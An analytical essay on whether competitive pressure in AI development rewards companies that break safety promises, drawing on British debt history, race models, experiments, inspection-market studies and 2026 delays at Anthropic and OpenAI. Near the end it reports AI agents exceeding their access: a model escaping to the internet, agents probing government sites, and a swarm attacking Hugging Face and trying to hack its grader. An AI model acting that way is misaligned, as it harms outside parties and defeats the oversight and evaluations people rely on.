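| Just before the Revolution | About £1 million | 6–30%, on small short-term loans |
| Early to mid-1690s | £8.4 million (1695) | 14%, on the first long-term loans |
| Late 1690s | £16.7 million (1697) | 6–8% |
| 1730s | £51.4 million (1730) | 3% |

Prices barely rose over the period, so inflation doesn't explain the growth in debt. By 1697 the debt was about 40% of national income, and North and Weingast think the borrowed money played a critical part in defeating France.

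Schultz and Weingast extended the argument to rivalries between states in *The Democratic Advantage* (2003). They argue that lenders will offer more when they can punish leaders who default, which liberal institutions let them do. A state with such institutions can therefore draw on more money in a prolonged struggle, despite its supposed weaknesses. France is the usual contrast. According to Stasavage in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, its kings paid significantly higher interest rates than Britain throughout the eighteenth century and defaulted in 1759 and 1770. The 1759 default came in the middle of a war with Britain. MR Online, a socialist website, puts the French rate at 6% or more, against 3–4% for Britain. At 3%, a government that can spare £1 million a year for interest can carry £33 million of debt. At 6% it can carry only half as much, so it has to raise taxes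 or stop fighting sooner.

France tried to copy its rival in 1716, when the Scottish financier John Law founded a bank in Paris, inspired partly by the Bank of England. Statute strictly limited how much currency the Bank of England could issue, but Law's bank needed only royal approval to issue more. It issued far too many notes and had collapsed by 1720. Stasavage concludes that rulers gain little by delegating to a bank if they can still change its terms whenever they like. An AI company might likewise gain little by giving powers to an independent board if it keeps the right to take them back.

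### Whether lenders rewarded the promise

Other historians doubt that being bound explains Britain's success. Sussman and Yafeh (2006) find in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* that British interest rates remained high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates also rose and fell with Dutch rates, which suggests that events outside Britain mattered. They find that Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection of property, and conclude that markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

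Stasavage accepts that rates eventually fell, but points out that Britain took more than 30 years to borrow as cheaply as Holland, and at times during those years paid as much as the French king. He thinks the constitution mattered less than who held power under it. Many of the government's creditors belonged to the Whig party, while the Tories drew support from landowners who resented paying taxes to service the debt. When the Tories took over in 1710, the price of Bank of England shares fell by 20% in a few months. Stasavage recounts in *Credible commitment* that the next year Parliament turned short-term navy debts into shares in a new South Sea Company without giving the lenders a choice. He also finds that interest rates between 1690 and 1730 were significantly lower when the Whigs controlled Parliament, even after allowing for inflation and the amount borrowed, though he had few observations.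 *What we can learn from the early history of sovereign debt* (2015) also gives more weight to who controls a country's institutions than to how impartial they are.

Cox defends a revised version of the original argument. He thinks that governments bind themselves one promise at a time, so the same government can be tightly bound by one promise and free to revise another. What a promise is worth to its holder depends on the probability P that the government can't change it alone:

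value of promise = P × (value if bound) + (1 − P) × (value if free)

Suppose a lender expects £100 if the government is bound by its promise and £40 if it is free. If the lender thinks there is a 90% chance that the government is bound, the promise is worth £94. At 50%, it is worth £70. Cox adds that a ruler can keep the letter of a promise and still ruin its value. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and the price fell to £220. Similarly, an AI company could keep a promise to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety by labelling other work as safety.

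Even if North and Weingast are right, a British lender differed from an investor in an AI company, because the Crown had made its promise to the same person who supplied the money. An AI company's promise to delay a dangerous model is mainly to the public, and an investor might gain if the company broke it. Promises about pay, privacy or contracts are closer to the British case, because they protect the people who supply what the company needs. Safety promises attract suppliers only if the suppliers care about safety, as some engineers clearly do. Governments might not, as Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department suggests.

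The British advantage also came slowly. Britain and France fought on and off for more than a century, so Britain could wait 30 or 40 years for lenders to trust it, whereas leads in AI usually last a few months. Trust, like the risk of a setback, therefore matters more the longer the race lasts. Lenders also tend to care less about political risk when money is plentiful, as it has been for the leading AI companies.

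### When a rival slows down too

A promise may also change what competitors do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe would hurt every company, whichever one caused it. As more companies join the race, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off, because staying out would not protect them from a rival's disaster.

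In this model, if one company convincingly commits to investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

A much simpler race shows why. The rules and numbers here are invented, but the trade-off is the same:

- Two companies, A and B, each split their resources between speed and safety.
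- A company's chance of winning is its share of everything the two spend on speed.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability equal to the fraction of its resources that it spent on speed.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. A disaster costs each company 1.

If B expects A to spend a fraction y of its resources on speed, B does best by spending a fraction √(1.5y² + 0.5y) − y of its own. Without commitments, each company spends 20%. The table shows what happens if A commits to spending less and B believes it.

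| A spends on speed | B spends on speed | Chance of disaster | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no commitment) | 20% | 20% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 15% | 13% | 39% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 12% | 10% | 29% | 0.18 | 0.52 |

B slows down because A is less of a threat, and because B's own safety matters more now that B is more likely to win. When A cuts its spending on speed to 10%, the risk of disaster falls by a third and both companies gain, but B gets most of the benefit and A becomes less likely to win. If A cuts to 5%, the race is safer still, but A ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing.

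So a promise can be good for the world, and even for the company that makes it, without helping that company win. This supports making credible promises, but not the claim that trusted developers come first. If anything, it suggests that the careful company will often lose to a rival that has become somewhat more careful. Someone worried about accidents should welcome that result, but it is less encouraging for someone who wants the winner to share power afterwards.

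The promise also has to be believable. Suppose B slows to 15% because it trusts A to spend 10%, but A secretly spends 18%. A's chance of winning rises to 54% and its expected payoff to 0.27, higher than in any row of the table. B can work this out too, so it has no reason to slow down in return for a promise that A could secretly break.

Companies may be able to restrain each other without binding themselves. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever AI gets ahead of it, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Each can hold back because it knows that if it speeds up, the other will too, and both will face more danger. But racing at full speed can also be stable, even if safety research moves almost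 as fast as the companies can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what their systems can do. This is a real problem in AI, where the best models are often still in-house.

### A reputation can be faked

Suppliers can only reward a company's reputation, because that is all they can see. A company might therefore do best by looking trustworthy until it can win by breaking its word. It could keep many promises that are easy to keep, use its good name to attract staff and money, and drop the one promise that is hard to keep when it finally applies.

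Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, asks the company's employees whether they think its leaders would keep their promises to them if the alternative was falling behind in the race. The question is part of a list in *What could be more topical on the EAF*. Years of good conduct on smaller matters don't settle the question, because an insincere company waiting for higher stakes would have behaved the same way as a sincere one.

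The temptation to break promises grows as the race nears its end. Suppose a good reputation is worth 10 a year to a company, and breaking a promise would gain it 30 at once. If the company expects to need its suppliers for another ten years, breaking the promise would lose it 100, so it keeps its word. If it expects to win within two years and need nobody's trust afterward, it would lose only 20, less than it would gain. Whatever their characters, leaders who expect AGI soon have less reason to protect their company's reputation than leaders who expect a long competition.

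Still, faking trustworthiness has drawbacks. An impostor has to behave well until the final stage, which benefits everyone else in the meantime. It also needs people to help it break its promise, including some who may have joined because of that promise. A company's promises are most informative when it keeps them at great expense and outsiders can watch. Turning away a large customer is therefore better evidence than publishing another policy, because only a very patient impostor would pay so much for its reputation.

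### A careful company can speed up the race

Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in his approach. A race to the top works best when the careful company leads, because it can then put more pressure on its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the strategy still works to some extent when that company isn't leading. Anthropic has tried to balance these effects for six years, making many mistakes, and he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

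Critics read that record differently. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the company's early researchers did not set an example that could have started a race to the top. It also complains that Anthropic has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations to commercialising models for Amazon and the military. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the more basic objection that nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like present methods. If they are right, better practices at the leading company do little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

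The invented race between A and B shows how little a newcomer would have to spend on speed to avoid raising the risk of disaster. If a third company joins on the same terms as the others, all three spend 25% of their resources on speed, and the risk rises from 20% to 25%. If the newcomer instead binds itself to spend 15%, the older companies spend 23% each because they have one more rival, and the risk is 21%. To keep the risk at 20%, the newcomer has to spend only about 10%, roughly half of what A and B each spent before it arrived. It then wins less than a fifth of the time.

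These figures leave out any effect of the newcomer's example, which Amodei is counting on. If its safety methods were cheap and its rivals copied them, a faster newcomer could still make the race safer. But a company that needs to lead to set an example can't also be the slow entrant that calms its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could reduce risk in some circumstances. A government can fund such a project without expecting it to win, whereas a private company has to keep persuading investors that it might win.

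Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about authoritarian states relies on the selection argument.

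## The case that the race weakens everyone's promises alike

A race can weaken promises without rewarding the companies that break them. If all the competitors face the same pressure and relax their promises to about the same extent, the winner will be no less bound than the losers, and computing power, skill or luck will decide who comes first.

Suppose two companies, North and South, have both promised to run safety tests, and each cancels its tests because it fears the other will. If North then wins because it has more chips, someone who looked only at the winner would see a company that broke its promise and came first, and would miss that South broke the same promise.

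Tegmark thinks something like this has happened in AI. In March 2026, just after Anthropic narrowed its commitment to delay dangerous models, he told Axios that all the labs succumb to the incentives. He called Anthropic "maybe" the most striking case, because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". If he is right, the company that drops the most promises isn't necessarily the least trustworthy, since it may have made more of them. Tegmark still holds the companies partly responsible, because he thinks they spent years stalling any broad regulation.

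If this view is correct, the companies in front should have kept their promises about as well as those behind. Evidence that companies are loosening their promises is therefore not enough to confirm it.

### Why a careful company might copy a reckless one

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows how companies with different values could end up behaving alike. In its model, several players develop the same risky technology, and each decides how much freedom, x, to give it. More freedom makes the technology more powerful, but too much causes a catastrophe, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

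- If any player crosses the threshold, every player gets −1.
- If nobody does, one player wins. A player's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α.
- The winner gets π, which can differ from player to player, and the losers get 0.

The number π measures how much a player wants to win compared with how much it fears a catastrophe. A player with a π of 0.1 would accept one more percentage point of catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by ten points. The exponent α measures how much a small technical advantage matters. If one of two players gives its technology 10% more freedom than the other does, that player wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% when α is 30.

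Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, whose colleagues feared in 1942 that a bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. Compton recalled thinking it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which amounts to a π of zero. But he later agreed to continue if the risk was below about three in a million. Polborn calls it "pure fantasy" that anyone could have calculated the risk so exactly.

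If a player is more careful than its most reckless rival, its caution doesn't make anybody safer, because the rival's choice alone determines the risk of catastrophe. Caution only makes the player less likely to win, so it relaxes its restrictions until it matches its rival. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all take the same risk, however differently they value winning.

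The player with the highest π determines which levels of risk can be an equilibrium, because it has the most to gain from pulling ahead. If that player doesn't want to take more risk, no other player will. Suppose there are two companies, α is 3, and the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. If both companies have a π of 0.01, the lowest risk at which neither wants to go further is 0.7%. If one of them has a π of 0.1 instead, the lowest such risk is 6.7%. The careful company then accepts nine times as much risk as it would against a rival like itself, and each company still has an even chance of winning.

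Everyone dropping every restriction is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by being the only careful one. When a small advantage is almost certain to decide the winner, dropping every restriction becomes the only equilibrium, even if all the players care far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

Polborn also finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. With many rivals, a small increase in risk is less likely to put a player ahead of all of them. His formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two players and 21% with ten, when α is 30 and π is 0.1. But the formula covers only small increases. At 21%, one of the ten players would gain by giving its technology 10% more freedom than the others do. If players can make increases of that size, the lowest risk that ten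 of them can sustain is about 34%, so extra rivals reduce the risk by less than the formula implies. In the later model that Polborn built with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra rivals make matters worse.

The finding that everyone takes the same risk assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. Polborn points out that if pushing the technology further costs money, players who care much less about winning may hold back. The race then selects for the player keenest to win, who takes more risk than the others and is more likely to succeed. His main model therefore fits a decision to remove a safeguard, which may cost nothing, better than a decision about how much to spend on the next system.

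The argument also fits shared catastrophes better than smaller accidents. If a company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company can protect its own customers by testing more, whatever its rivals do. That would give a careful company a reason not to copy a reckless one.

### A race for a £2 prize

Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people behave in a simplified race. They paired online participants at random and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them 1 step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

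Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in every round. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe a third of the time faced a 20% risk.

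The table shows how often people played Unsafe after the first round, and what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Share of moves that were Unsafe | Earnings if both always play Safe | Earnings if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | £1.18 | £1.22 |
| 60% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.54 |
| 90% | 56% | £1.18 | £0.14 |

At the two higher levels of risk, people played Unsafe more than half the time, although both players would have earned far more by always playing Safe.

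Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, also did not have the expected effect. The researchers added the 10% group later. About 69% of that group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so its higher rate of Unsafe play may partly reflect who took part. After adjusting for nationality and other differences, the researchers found no significant effect of the maximum risk.

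The evidence for adaptation comes from analyses that were not planned in advance. In one, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high right after the rival played Unsafe as right after the rival played Safe. We would expect this if ordinary people match a rival's risks whatever their own taste for risk. But the size of the effect is uncertain. It was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play throughout.

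Despite the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the player behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead took, if anything, slightly more risks.

The rules largely guarantee that winners will have played Unsafe more often than losers, so that finding is weak evidence that the race rewards recklessness. Both players in a race play the same number of rounds, and each advances one step per round plus half a step for every Unsafe move. After nine rounds, someone with five Unsafe moves has gone 11.5 steps and someone with four has gone 11. Unless the players tie, the one with more Unsafe moves always wins. A careful player has no other way to catch up, such as better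 engineers or a lucky breakthrough.

Winners who often played Unsafe also tended to have rivals who did. Players may have copied each other, but some of this pattern would appear even if they had ignored each other, because the winner always has at least as many Unsafe moves as the loser. A high number for the loser therefore means a high number for the winner.

A player can win the game by being only slightly less careful than a rival. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move decides the race. Over nine rounds, that move brings only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Always playing Safe therefore can't survive as a strategy in the researchers' own model of the game, because a rival can beat it at little risk.

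### Whether competition makes people behave worse

Every participant in the race experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less careful. That requires comparing people who compete with people who don't. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, recruited independent research teams to design 45 such experiments. Each team decided how to create competition and how to measure moral behaviour. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 participants to an experiment and to its competitive or non-competitive version.

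Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about 0.085 standard deviations. A typical person in the competitive groups behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the non-competitive groups, just below the midpoint. People were randomly assigned to compete, so the difference reflects how they responded to competition, not a tendency for people who behave worse to enter competitions.

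The effect varied between experiments by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues found strong evidence of harm in four experiments and of improvement in one. They estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave better in roughly three out of ten such experiments. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest showed no clear effect when analysed separately. A single experiment, such as the AI race game, is therefore weak evidence of what competition does in general.

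Experiments like these are still useful because they can show that a rival's presence or behaviour by itself changes what people do, even when those people have no special appetite for risk or history of dishonesty. That makes it harder to argue that only unusually reckless people would cut corners in a race.

These experiments show much less about how far a company would go. Someone competing for £2 has little to gain by cutting corners. A company might behave worse because the prize is enormous, or better because an accident could ruin it. A company also has a board, lawyers and engineers who may object, whereas participants in the race game decided alone and anonymously, with two minutes for each move. The participants had no time to earn a reputation, which the trust argument treats as the main benefit of keeping promises.

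The participants hadn't promised to play Safe either, so an Unsafe move didn't break a promise. An Unsafe move also put only the player's own earnings at risk, while an AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race. Some participants might have been more careful if a setback had cost a stranger money.

### When a rival opens nearby

Vehicle inspection offers evidence from real businesses. Many governments license private garages to test cars' emissions. A garage must fail cars that pollute too much, but its customers want to pass and can take their repair work elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State.

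Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which differences between cars and places the researchers accounted for. That is a small change overall, but only 7% of cars fail, so each extra rival let through one or two in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't be sure competition was the cause, since garages don't open at random. Two comparisons make it more likely:

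- Some garages test only the vehicles of a single owner, such as a city or a power company, and don't compete for customers. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- The effect almost vanished for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests are harder to manipulate. Competition seems to have weakened the rule mainly where garages could easily break it.

A much larger effect appeared in Chile, where the government controls how many companies inspect cars in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) compares results from over 15 million inspections of older cars before and after a competitor arrived. At the companies already in the market, the share of cars that passed rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share that failed the emissions test fell from about 10% to about 5%. Nearby monitoring stations recorded about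 20% more air pollution.

The change was greatest where the arrival ended a monopoly, and further competitors made little difference. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already faced a lot of competition. When they used the New York method in Santiago, which has many inspection companies, they also found virtually no effect.

The Chilean study is perhaps the best field evidence that competition changes how the same businesses behave. The existing companies began passing more cars at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently to win customers' loyalty in advance. In the researchers' model of a market with two similar companies, either both cheat or neither does. A lone cheat would gain so many customers that the other company would have to follow, unless cheating was too risky for both. With three or more companies, honest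 ones and cheats can sometimes coexist, because a company gains few extra customers by cheating when several others already do.

Sweden designed its inspection market to discourage cheating, but competition had a similar effect there. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections and found that stations facing more competition were more lenient. Competition may affect carmakers in the same way. Fiercer competition was associated with more cheating on emissions in research described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

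Unlike AI companies, garages have customers who usually want them to break the rules. In New York and Chile the government also sets or caps the price of a test, so leniency is one of the few ways garages can compete. Some AI customers want fewer restrictions, but others want a supplier that protects their data or a model that has passed thorough tests. Competition for those customers could strengthen a company's promises.

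### Who enters the race and who rises

Even if all the leading companies behave alike, selection may have happened earlier. Someone who thinks that building superintelligence would be reckless is unlikely to start a company to build it. A cautious company might also drop out before reaching the front. The remaining competitors would be similar partly because companies that differed had already dropped out or never entered. Comparing the company in first place with the one in third would not reveal this, so a fair test would have to include those missing companies.

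The New York garages offer some support for this reply. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of a garage in its first year by about 0.29 percentage points, four times as much as at an established garage. But with no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established ones, so they were more lenient only if they had at least five rivals nearby, and the average was fewer than two. The figures are therefore less clear than Bennett and colleagues suggest when they conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom".

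New garages were also likely to fail. Of those that opened during the study, 40% closed in their first year and another 34% in their second. They may have been lenient because they were desperate for customers, not because their owners were less honest. Bennett and colleagues mention a theory that newcomers are more likely to break rules but become more compliant once they are established. That would suggest that newcomers adapt to their circumstances, and that a company's conduct can improve when its position becomes safer.

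Research on the inspectors themselves points to both processes. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, found that inspectors who work at several garages pass more or fewer cars depending on each garage's norms. Garages also filter their staff. *Ethical fit, diversity, and attrition* compares inspectors' records of fraud before they were hired with those of the garages they joined, and finds that the closeness of the match strongly influenced how long the inspectors stayed. In other work, Pierce and Snyder found that inspectors who committed fraud kept their jobs longer, as did employees of fraudulent garages.

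These studies look at who stays in a job and don't follow promotions, but even a small bias in promotions could have a large effect over a career. In an invented example, half of a company's junior staff would break an inconvenient promise and half would keep it. At each of five promotions, those who would break it are 25% more likely to move up, perhaps because they ship products sooner. By the top level, they outnumber the others three to one. Each promotion might seem reasonable, and nobody would need to intend the result. A company that rewarded people for defending its promises would produce the opposite result.

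Entry into the race can also select for people who care about safety, as Amodei's account of Anthropic's aims suggests. But Anthropic's founders had to believe that joining the race was better than staying out, so people who thought nobody should build such systems would not have founded it, however much they cared about safety.

The effects of selection inside a company could also outlast the race. A company that cancelled its safety tests under pressure would be less likely to bring them back if the people who wanted the tests had left and the people who cancelled them were in charge.

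## How much time dropping a promise saves

The argument that the least bound developers win assumes that dropping a promise saves enough time to matter. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their models several times for safety reasons, and we know roughly how long most of those delays lasted. We can compare their lengths with the leads the companies were defending.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic accepted the longest delay. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei gave these dates in an October post on X and wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

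OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with much of its work on Astra, a then-unreleased model that it thought might have dangerous hacking abilities. It gave no length for either hold. But it reached that view of Astra on 7 August, and Outlook Business reported in early September that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra, so the hold on Astra probably lasted a month at most.

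OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) linked the halt to reports that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI instead said it stopped because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company announced the halt on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, so it lost about six days, or slightly more if it had stopped before the announcement.

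On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases, but Amodei's text applies the delay of "at least six weeks" to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

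Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the table, "a few months" means three, which is about the longest any company has led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4.

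| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Did an earlier promise require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos-class models | About 4 months | 133% | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 15% | Perhaps in part |
| OpenAI's September halt in training | About 6 days | 7% | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least 46% | No |
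| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Up to 15% each time | No, it is a new promise |

Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

### What a delay really costs

These percentages can overstate how far a company falls behind. A developer that keeps a finished model from the public can still use it to build the next one, so the Mythos delay probably reduced Anthropic's sales more than it slowed its progress. The lost sales may have been considerable. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, and it had sold them to the general public for only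 half of that time.

The 14-day wait will set the company back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the older model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, the setback is a little over two days. If it would double the speed of research, the setback is a week. The setback therefore grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when rivals have the most to gain by not waiting.

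A delay also matters less if rivals are delayed too. OpenAI lost nearly three weeks of some kinds of training between July and October, and Anthropic is giving up six weeks of pretraining. These aren't the same kind of work, but if they were equally valuable, Anthropic would lose about three weeks relative to OpenAI, not six.

The pretraining delay may also be setting Anthropic back by less than six weeks of useful work. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started pretraining.

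Keeping a safety promise can also take staff and computing power, which the length of a delay doesn't measure. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If they stay there after January, the move could slow the company for longer than the delay does. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and said that meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

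### Which delays a promise required

Most of these delays show how much time the companies were willing to give up in 2026, but not how much they would have saved by breaking their promises. Dropping a promise saves a company time only if the company would otherwise have kept it and had to wait as a result. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training its next models, and he listed the Mythos delay among the company's costly decisions. OpenAI stopped training in September because of something a model had just done.

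OpenAI's summer slowdown is the clearest case of a promise that applied. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to pause development once a model reached a "Critical" level of risk, so that it could work out further safeguards. When OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it paused many of the tasks that involved Astra but let some of its training and testing continue under OpenAI's strictest security rules.

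Even in this case, it is hard to say how much delay the promise caused, because OpenAI was already repairing its defences after the Hugging Face incident. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but a company in that position might well have slowed down without any promise. If so, dropping the promise would have saved OpenAI a few weeks at most, and perhaps no time at all.

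OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser, and OpenAI said it was adding safeguards. Still, the timing points to a problem with using these delays as evidence. If companies tend to revise their most demanding promises before they have to keep them, as Anthropic did with its RSP in February, the promises they keep will mostly be ones that cause little delay. A strict promise to stop until a model is demonstrably safe might delay a developer by many months, but nobody has measured such a delay because no frontier developer has yet kept such a promise for that long.

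The evidence therefore supports the first premise only weakly. Some safety measures have delayed frontier developers long enough to lose a narrow lead. But the one delay that an earlier promise plausibly required was short, and the company might have accepted it even without the promise.

### Amodei's list and Calvin's

Anthropic's critics argue that counting its delays gives too flattering a picture. One of them is Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. In October 2026, after the leak of a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, he listed nine things the company had done that seemed to conflict with its stated concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises his list:

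- Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Its model Claude was leading 26% of AI development tasks.
- It had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable, and had written a weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding rules on using models inside the company.
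- It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back.
- It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- Its draft bill would have overridden parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost. Anthropic had held back Mythos, supported California's SB 53, restricted biology questions so tightly that rivals used the limits as a sales argument against it, and refused to sell to companies controlled from China. It had also clashed with the Defense Department, backed export controls, published long safety reports and an essay on policy, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

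He defended the changes to Anthropic's frameworks as necessary for flexibility and described the chips, computing deals and research spending as ordinary business that began before his call to slow down. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's nine decisions had serious downsides, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

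Only the Mythos decision on Amodei's list has a length of time attached. Anthropic lost money, customers or political goodwill through the others. Those losses may eventually slow a company down, but it is hard to estimate by how many weeks. These decisions are better evidence about whether Anthropic will make sacrifices than about how much they have slowed it down.

Calvin's complaints about computing power and research bear more directly on the race. A company can accept a delay and still move faster overall if it spends enough on speeding up. Suppose new chips and AI assistants make Anthropic's research 10% faster than it would have been. It would then make up a six-week delay in 60 weeks. At 50% faster, it would need only 12. Its rivals are also buying chips and automating research, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily regain its position that quickly. Still, this suggests that a promise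 to wait may restrain a company much less than the length of the wait implies if the promise doesn't limit what the company does to speed up before and afterwards.

### What the Hugging Face incident cost OpenAI

A company that moves too fast can also lose time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe.

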